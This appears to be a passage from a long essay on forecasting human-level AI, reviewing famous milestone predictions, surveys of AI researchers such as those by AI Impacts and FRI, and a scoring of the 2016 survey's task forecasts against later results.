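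### Four supposed signs of general intelligence

In 1958 Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue, however, could only play chess. Its special chips searched about 200 million positions a second, according to HackerNoon's *machines that play deep blue*, and it scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. *AI as Sport*, a 1997 review in Science, describes Deep Blue's victory as the culmination of 22 years of engineering.

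Go was the next milestone, because it has far too many possible moves for the approach used in chess. Soon after Kasparov's defeat, the *New York Times* quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat the best human players. The article added that such a win would be a sign of AI becoming as good as the real thing. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years after Kasparov's defeat. It combined a search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions, which they had learned to do from human games and from playing against itself. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Even at Go, superhuman programs can have serious weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur beat KataGo, another such program, in 14 games out of 15 by slowly surrounding its stones, a tactic researchers had discovered by training a second program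 to find weaknesses in KataGo's play.

Winograd schemas seemed harder to solve with narrow tricks. They are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone is no help. Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed them as a test in 2011 and thought that a machine that answered reliably would very probably be doing what we call thinking in a person. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58%. By 2019, a language model trained on a huge amount of text and then on thousands of similar puzzles got about 90%. The same model scored only 79% on a larger set from which researchers had removed puzzles whose word associations gave away the answer, while people scored 94%. Some of the model's success therefore came from word associations.

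The oldest of the four predictions is Alan Turing's. In 1950 he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell the machine from the person. He expected that by about 2000 the average judge would be wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more demanding version in 2025, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at once. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to play a particular kind of young person, and 36% of the time without that role. A five-minute chat tests whether a system can sound like a person, which is much easier than doing a person's job.

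Sceptics often cite these four cases together to show that passing a test never implies general intelligence, but the cases are not equally good evidence. Deep Blue could play one game. The design behind AlphaGo soon learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. A general language model with some extra training solved the Winograd schemas, and GPT-4.5 was a commercial product that also wrote code and explained tax forms. So the systems that passed were becoming much more general, even though each test proved weaker than its supporters had hoped. (François Chollet designed the first of the ARC-AGI tests partly because systems could pass older ones without being good at learning anything new.)

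### Moravec's paradox

All four tests involve things that people find difficult or distinctively human. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that such things are a poor guide to what is difficult for machines. Making a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers was comparatively easy, but giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was very hard. Moravec explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so these skills feel effortless although they take an enormous amount of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because we're bad at it.

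If Moravec is right, most lists of milestones are biased. They tend to include championships, exams and famous theorems, and to leave out walking through a cluttered kitchen, because people don't think of that as an achievement. Simon and Newell's four predictions covered chess, mathematics, music and psychology, but not seeing or moving.

Moravec's paradox is less useful for predicting what machines will learn to do next. Recognising objects in photographs relies on a skill that evolved long ago, but machines improved at it within a few years once researchers had large neural networks and millions of labelled pictures. The pattern may also be weaker than it seems, because many tasks are hard for both people and machines, or easy for both, and these get less attention because they are unsurprising.

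### Self-driving cars

Driving is mostly perception and movement, and most adults learn it in weeks. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held three contests for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best entry covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In November 2007 six finished a 60-mile course through a mock town, obeying traffic rules among other moving cars. Someone counting these milestones would naturally have concluded that driverless driving was nearly solved.

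Many people in the industry expected self-driving cars to arrive soon. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted a million robotaxis on the road within about a year. In October 2020 Google's sister company Waymo opened the first service that let the public ride with nobody at the wheel, in the Phoenix area. That was 13 years after the last of DARPA's three contests for driverless cars, which were held between 2004 and 2007.

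Second Thoughts attributes the delay to the order in which engineers encounter problems. They can't learn how a car copes with rubbish blowing across the road until it can stay in its lane, and it won't travel far enough to encounter many fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. Some situations were hard to imagine beforehand, such as people disabling driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or a car run by Cruise, Waymo's main American rival, driving into a construction site and stopping in wet concrete. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business the following year.

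The final stretch can take a long time even if progress doesn't slow down. American drivers travel roughly 500,000 miles for every crash reported to the police. Suppose engineers start with a car that makes a dangerous mistake every 10 miles and reduce the rate tenfold every three years. After six years it makes one every 1,000 miles, and it completes a 20-mile demonstration without one 98 times out of 100. Matching human drivers would take another eight years at the same pace. Someone who judged by the demonstrations would think the work was finished when it was less than half done, and would mistake the remaining years of steady progress for a stall.

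Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu runs a similar service in China. Both companies keep their cars within approved areas, and staff can advise a car remotely when its software has trouble with a situation. So LeCun and the people who answered him in November 2026 were both right about driverless cars. The forecasts of the 2010s were badly wrong about the date, but the claim that driverless cars would have to wait for human-level AI also looks wrong, at least for a service within a limited area.

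Self-driving is an imperfect comparison for AGI because a mistake on the road can kill someone. An AI system that drafts reports can be useful while it still makes frequent mistakes, so companies can sell it and learn from how people use it much earlier. Work where errors can do serious harm, such as surgery or running a power grid, is probably more like driving.

### What selected cases leave out

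Cases like these can support either side. Sceptics cite Simon's ten years for chess and Musk's million robotaxis, while optimists cite Hut's hundred years for Go and Dreyfus losing to a computer. These examples are all accurate, but people remember them because the predictions were so wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often predictions fail or in which direction. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studies five cases closely, including Dreyfus's, but its sample is also limited to famous predictions.

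Unless AGI is already here, history also contains no example of researchers overcoming the last obstacle to it. Every obstacle they have overcome so far had others behind it, but that would be true whether one obstacle remains or many.

A more systematic approach is to collect every prediction one can find. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range and the 50% year if it gave one. When a prediction was about something slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

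Predicted dates often differed by fifty years between experts. The most common range was 16 to 25 years away, given in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had placed AI about as far in the future as the others did. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve the predictions. They also found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

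They attributed this to AGI forecasters getting no feedback. They added that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning work that mainly takes time and money, but bad at predicting "insight". They gave a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of insight and thought one was probably not about to arrive because the problem was so old, but Alpoge and Claude announced a proof 14 years later.

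The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had a column for how people reached their predictions, but none for whether they were experts. Exactly 62 predictions were marked "expert authority" in that column. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant.

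Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. Of the researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% gave a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The groups are small, but the tendency to say "about 20 years" seems real, and strongest among people whose careers depend on AGI. The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks, because only predictions with fairly early dates could have failed by 2012. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050, for example, hadn't yet been proved wrong.

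A complete database of public predictions would still leave out the people who never made one. AI Impacts (2015) cleaned up the same data and compared it with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave dates something like a decade later than the public statements, and the rest roughly agreed with them. People who expect a surprising date are presumably more eager to announce it. The six earliest predictions in the data were all unusually optimistic, but most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the 1970s apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to list that whole survey as one prediction, with the same weight as one person's prediction.

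## Surveys that ask researchers for dates

A survey can reach researchers who would never announce a date in public. AI Impacts has run four large surveys since 2016, with nearly identical questions. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

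For that round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. The table gives the years by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, and of full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

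| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed until 2022, then moved 18 years earlier over the next two surveys, to 2042. The first of those surveys took place about a year after ChatGPT was released. The 2042 forecast is already old, since respondents gave it in December 2024, before seeing any model released in 2025 or 2026.

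### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in what year the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers to get that person's probability for every year, then averaged everyone's probabilities year by year (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The reported date of 2047 is the year in which that average reached 50%, not the date a typical respondent gave.

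This is also why two different dates circulate for the 2016 survey. Respondents who were asked for a year gave a median of 2056, 40 years after the survey, for a 50% chance of HLMI. Averaging the curves from both halves of the sample gives 2061, or 45 years.

The same thing happens with full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years in 2016, which gives 2116, while the averaged curves give 2138. In the 2023 survey, the averaged figure moved 22 years earlier, from 2138 to 2116. Someone who compared the 2016 median with the 2023 averaged figure would miss this change, because both happen to be 2116.

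### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers asked for a year give earlier forecasts than researchers asked for a probability. In 2016, the first group's median answer was a 50% chance within 40 years, while the second group gave a 30% chance for the same period. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers from 2023 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* In those answers, researchers asked for a year gave a 50% chance within 20 years, and those asked for a probability gave 30%.

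When Grace and colleagues averaged the curves from the 2023 survey, the forecast for HLMI was 17 years away among people asked for a year and 34 years away among people asked for a probability. The published figure of 24 years gives the two groups equal weight. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which version of the question is more accurate. The gap may arise because people asked when the chance will reach 90% have to assume that it will, whereas people asked about the next 20 years can answer 5%.

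The move towards earlier dates is too big for this effect to explain. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years both groups together gave in 2022. Adding the extra venues also apparently made little difference to the answers.

It's harder to say what changed people's minds. The 2022 and 2023 questionnaires shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play. On average the expected dates for these came forward by only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Over the same period HLMI came forward by 13 years and full automation by 48. If respondents had been counting milestones, one would expect the tasks to have moved more. (Most of the tasks were less than ten years away to begin with, though, so they had little room to move. Measured as a share of the remaining wait, the difference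 is smaller.)

### Most tasks soon, every occupation much later

In 2023 the respondents expected nearly all of the 39 tasks on the full list to be feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues give the number of exceptions as four in one place and list six in another:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Replicate a good machine learning paper | 12 |
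| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a good machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

In the same survey, the forecast was 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for full automation. This gap is weaker evidence than it first appears that many researchers believe in a hard remainder, with most things coming soon and the last few much later.

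The date for HLMI is, if anything, too early to fit the task answers. HLMI has to do every task better than people, including the slowest of the 39 on the survey's list, which respondents expected to take 27 years. It should take longer still, since any of the tasks could overrun. The slowest task was solving a famous open problem, which may not count as a task that human workers can do. (Alpoge and Claude announced a proof of one of the Millennium problems three years after the survey.) But the respondents put HLMI slightly before that task, whereas someone who believed in a hard remainder would put it well after.

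The gap between HLMI and full automation has the opposite problem, because it is far too large. Occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation, or very nearly, so full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. An obstacle that holds up one should hold up the other. These are the raw median answers from 2023, in which the order is reversed:

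| Question | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

AI Impacts put the two questions to different groups, so no respondent had to reconcile answers to both. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, and then wait several generations to use it. He suspects that they chose not to think about it too hard.

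Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but offer several possibilities. The risk of major disruption, such as war or collapse, can't explain much of it. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without such disruption, so they may have allowed for it when answering the other questions. But for that to lower a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, they would have to think a major disruption in those 20 years was at least 93% likely.

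They also suggest that people who read "occupations" may have thought of physical work. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Construction, repair and cleaning weren't in the top five, so respondents mostly didn't expect jobs that rely on manual dexterity to be the last automated. They had just answered a question about automating AI researchers, which may have made them think of jobs like their own.

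Some respondents probably ignored the instruction to consider only whether automation is feasible, and estimated when it would actually happen. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an economy without workers, even though machines can be capable of a task without any company using them to replace anyone.

The explanation most favourable to the hard-remaining-problem view is that the order of the questions made some respondents think harder. Before giving a date for full automation, one group considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of the job that would be hardest to automate. The group asked about "every task" could answer with a typical task in mind. If this explanation is right, the later date reflects more careful thought, and 2047 is the date researchers give when they haven't been reminded of the difficult cases. But thinking about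 one very difficult job can also distort a forecast, and the survey doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

Someone could also consistently believe that machines will do each task separately long before any machine can combine them into a job. This is similar to the argument about bookkeepers and continual learning. The reasoning is sound only if remembering, coordinating and deciding what to do next are not themselves tasks, which is debatable.

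So the gap is mostly an effect of wording, in that no single set of beliefs about technology would produce it. Forecasters can still learn from it that a researcher's date depends heavily on what the question brings to mind.

### Two groups behind one average

Adamczewski found that, when asked about full automation by 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The average of 50% around 2116 therefore combines the views of many researchers who think full automation will have happened decades earlier with those of many who think it will still be far off, and doesn't reflect what a researcher typically believes.

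The method of combining answers greatly affects the result when opinion is this divided. If five people give an event a chance of 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 92%, the average is 38% but the middle answer is 5%. With AI Impacts' method, the chance of full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because the average can't rise that far while so many people remain near zero.

Adamczewski prefers the median answer for each year. He also treats HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question and pools them with equal weight. By this method, researchers see a 20% chance of automating everything by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. They still disagree widely, with the middle half of the answers for 2048 running from 1% to 60%.

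One objection is that if the two questions measure different things, 2073 doesn't answer either one. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools people asked for years with people asked for probabilities, even though the two groups' dates differ by a factor of two, and nobody complains. He is only moderately confident in the pooling and has very little confidence that the middle answer is better than the average. I would give 2073 no more weight than he does.

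He argues for a single pooled estimate partly because of how people use the survey. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. A reader who knows that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" has usually not heard the survey's estimate for full automation.

### Who answers, and what they think they are answering

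Most researchers invited to take these surveys don't reply. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed to its 15% response rate and worried that people with little interest in the dangers of AI had never opened the questionnaire. The survey team compared response rates across groups and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about the characteristics the team could look up, but it had no way to check what the 85% who didn't reply thought about AGI.

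The sample can also lean toward later dates. Leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their staff are probably underrepresented, as Portfolio notes. Those companies' executives tend to give much earlier dates than the surveys do. Respondents' backgrounds matter too, since in 2023 those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

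Many respondents seem unaware of how much their forecasts differ. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Yet the middle 70% of raw answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in late 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress*. It asked about machines that can do "every or almost every" task people can do now. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2060, almost exactly the date that AI Impacts got for a stricter version in 2016 and 2022, even though an easier target should come sooner. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was small and the change could easily be chance. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in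 AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, which limits the comparison.

Changing "every task" to "almost every task" apparently made no difference to the date, while changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved it by about 70 years. Under the hard-remaining-problem view, the opposite should happen, because the last few tasks are the hardest.

### A panel that includes forecasters

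The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys the same people repeatedly. Its panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. FRI also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

The April and May 2026 round, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked about AGI, using a demanding definition. AGI had to be a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects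 it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition. Taking the 80% into account, the experts' chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and it passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as if one person had given them all, so it's only approximate.)

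That is about 15 years later than the 2042 that AI Impacts got for HLMI, even though HLMI sounds harder because it covers physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But the panel's AGI has to be on sale, while HLMI only has to be feasible. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, and the two dates are different statistics. Given the framing effects in AI Impacts' own surveys, a 15-year gap between two differently worded questions isn't surprising.

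Requiring most of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived makes the forecast partly a forecast of other people's opinions. FRI uses this condition because there is no accepted test for AGI. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 and ten years of argument about it should answer 2045. FRI had already corrected an earlier report because of an error involving this type of question, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

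The panel gives better evidence of belief in a hard remainder than AI Impacts' two questions do, because the same people dated two plainly different events. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. So the experts put about 20 years between a system that can usually do a programmer's day of work and one that can do nearly every desk job very well. They could still be thinking of many medium-sized problems rather than one big one, and part of the 20 years may be for costs to fall and for colleagues to agree.

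The experts also disagree about individual milestones. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

### Whether current methods are enough

Some surveys have asked directly about obstacles to AGI. In 2025 a panel convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. When asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

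A clear majority therefore thought something was missing, but this is little evidence about dates. The answers also depend on what respondents counted as a current approach. The training method behind o1 was about six months old at the time, so one respondent could have counted more of it as "scaling up" and another as the sort of new idea that scaling needs.

The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers a similar question in October 2026 and also asked them for dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, reports the results. In the survey, AGI meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Among respondents, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be.

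On dates, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The poll is small, and anyone with a preprint could qualify, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But at least 18% of the respondents must believe that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and will arrive within five years, assuming that nobody who thinks AGI is already here also thinks it needs a breakthrough.

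## How dated milestone forecasts turned out

Besides dates for AGI, the 2016 survey collected forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Ten years later, many of those forecasts can be checked against what happened. If researchers can't predict when individual milestones will be reached, an AGI date based on counting them deserves little trust.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the exact wording. Each respondent got four of the tasks at random. As with HLMI, some gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave probabilities for set dates. "Feasible" meant one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Only 24 to 52 people considered each task, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, so the median for any single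 task is rough.

### The Brier score

Forecasters usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a computer will win a certain contest by 2025 and a 30% chance that one will write a bestseller by then. If only the first happens, the squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. If only the second happens, the score is (0.64 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.565.

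A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

### The 2016 tasks after six and a half years

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the 32 tasks in February 2023, using the answers from respondents who had given years. He used a cutoff of 5.5 years after the survey, one year less than the time that had passed, because the definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory another year to do the work. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of the tasks to have happened, and he judged that ten had (90% confidence interval 7 to 15). The experts' Brier score was 0.21.

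He also scored some altered versions of the forecasts.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times less time | 0.29 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times less time | 0.24 |
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| Every task takes 1.5 times longer | 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore took this as slight evidence that the experts were about right on the general pace and order of progress. His figures support the claim about pace better than the claim about order.

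A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks but expected nine of the 32 to happen, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. The experts' opinions about which tasks would come first therefore barely improved their score. The shuffled score of 0.31 makes those opinions look more useful, but Levermore got it from a single random shuffle, and shuffling also puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks, which the Brier score penalizes heavily. Averaged over all shuffles of the forecasts in his table, the score is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts did.

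Levermore notes that he could count only results that laboratories had made public, and that some of his verdicts were subjective. He also rounded probabilities down, so a task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counted as 10%. He thought this was unfair to the experts, but it apparently did not worsen their score, which is still about 0.22 if one instead estimates the probability at 5.5 years by linear interpolation between the dates they gave.

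The rounding exaggerates the penalty for moving the dates. With straight lines, the score is about 0.23 if every task takes 1.5 times as long and 0.25 if every task takes two-thirds as long. The experts' dates still score best, but only slightly, so this is weak evidence against a somewhat faster or slower pace.

A single verdict can noticeably change the score. Another version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives a score of 0.19. Levermore apparently changed two verdicts between the versions after a reader objected. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft II players, and that it could explain its moves in computer games. The StarCraft change did not affect the score, because he used a forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 either way. The whole increase came from the other task, for which he used a forecast of 10%.

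Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same tasks a few months later. His list of completed tasks matches Levermore's except that he added the high-school history essay. Levermore had held back because he couldn't find a well-documented case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks, and one history teacher had given two of them nine out of 20 or less. Alexander concluded that experts had placed six tasks too early and six too late, with no consistent bias. (A strict reading of his table gives eight that came later than expected, three of them by a year or less.)

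Alexander considered the essay forecast one of his best examples of the experts' accuracy, since they had predicted 2023. But 2023 was only seven years after the survey, and he came to suspect that the experts had been lucky.

### The same questions six years later

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. This time, Alexander counted nine tasks that arrived earlier than the experts expected and none that arrived late. Eight of the nine came so early that the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. (His first table counts two more tasks as done, so the nine should perhaps be eleven.)

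Some of these tasks were already finished when the experts gave a date for them. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Alexander considered whether such questions had simply confused people. He compared them with five tasks that were fair to ask about at the time. ChatGPT completed those five about three months after the survey, but the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

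The lack of late milestones is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so when Alexander wrote in 2023, he could only have observed milestones arriving early. The eight events that happened despite being given less than a 10% chance are much better evidence, because 32 such forecasts should produce about three surprises at most.

Alexander suggests that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever the year. He compares this to Platt's Law, which says that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. If experts consistently date easy-sounding tasks three years ahead and medium ones five to ten, one group will eventually give those answers at the right moment and look prescient. If the experts had tracked real progress and nothing had surprised them, their dates would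 have stayed the same between 2016 and 2022. If they had repeated the same waits, their dates would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 experts expected AI to accomplish the tasks and the order in which it did. In both surveys, experts expected Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, to be among the earliest, but no program had beaten the best human players at it.

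### Ten years on

The survey's tenth anniversary was in May and June 2026. Among people who gave years, the median was ten years or less for 28 of the 32 tasks, and exactly ten years for 15 of those. A median of exactly ten years means an even chance, so these people expected fewer than 28 tasks to be done by now. If we again interpolate linearly between their answers, the expected total is 18 or 19. People who gave probabilities were more cautious, and their median probabilities for the same ten years add up to about 13 tasks.

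The clearest new result is in running. The survey's median forecast was ten years until a two-legged robot would beat the fastest humans over 5 kilometres of city streets. In April 2026 a robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing without remote control in 50 minutes 26 seconds (Mint, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record*, 2026). The human record is about 57 minutes. At the robot's average pace, 5 kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, also faster than any human has run that distance.

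BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that the winning robot crashed near the finish and people had to pick it up. At a robotics competition in August, another humanoid ran 1,500 metres in 2 minutes 21.6 seconds, more than a minute under the human record. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) quotes the robotics analyst Scott Walter, who credits such records mostly to mechanical optimisation for a single task. These robots are closer to Deep Blue than to a general system, but the survey question covered only the race.

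A milestone can look remote until shortly before someone reaches it. In 2025 the winning robot took 2 hours 40 minutes to run the same half-marathon, and someone tallying the tasks that year would have concluded that robots were nowhere near winning. The 2022 respondents had moved their forecast for the race to 2032.

AI progressed far faster in mathematics than the respondents expected. They thought it would take 35 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. Although the score is self-reported, FrontierMath results since then make it credible.

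The forecast for routinely proving new theorems good enough for top journals was 50 years. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpoge and Claude announced would meet that standard if it holds up. But the task also requires the system to work without people and to come up with the theorems itself, and this proof met neither condition. The task therefore doesn't seem finished, although it no longer looks 40 years away.

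Some tasks that were supposed to be easy are still unsolved. The median forecast for robots folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee was 5.5 years. The evidence that they still can't do this is indirect. In August 2026 the Chinese newspaper People's Daily described housekeeping robots as "still in the pilot and validation phase", according to ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026). Robots that could fold clothes at a shop employee's speed would probably be past that phase, though a laboratory might manage this one task sooner.

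Few people are still working on the Angry Birds and StarCraft II tasks. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it wasn't reliably better than the best players and didn't play from a video of the screen, which the survey required. A leading laboratory could perhaps finish either task within a year, and if so, that task already counts as feasible under the survey's definition.

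The tally below is our own, and covers only ten of the tasks.

| Task | Median wait in 2016 | Done by late 2026? | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 3 years | Yes, in 2019 | Levermore; Alexander | High |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 4 years | No known win | Alexander, as of 2023 | Low |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 5 years | No known win | AlphaStar's results in 2019 | Medium |
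| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.5 years | Probably not | ETV Bharat on household robots | Low to medium |
| Write a good school history essay | 7 years | Yes, by 2023 | Alexander | High |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 10 years | Yes, in 2021 | Levermore; Alexander | High |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 years | Yes, in 2022 | Levermore; Alexander | Medium |
| Win a 5-kilometre race on two legs | 10 years | Yes, in 2026 | Mint; BGR | Medium to high |
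| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | Yes, in 2025 | DeepSeek's own report | High |
| Routinely prove new, publishable theorems | 50 years | Not clearly | The Riemann Hypothesis proof | Low |

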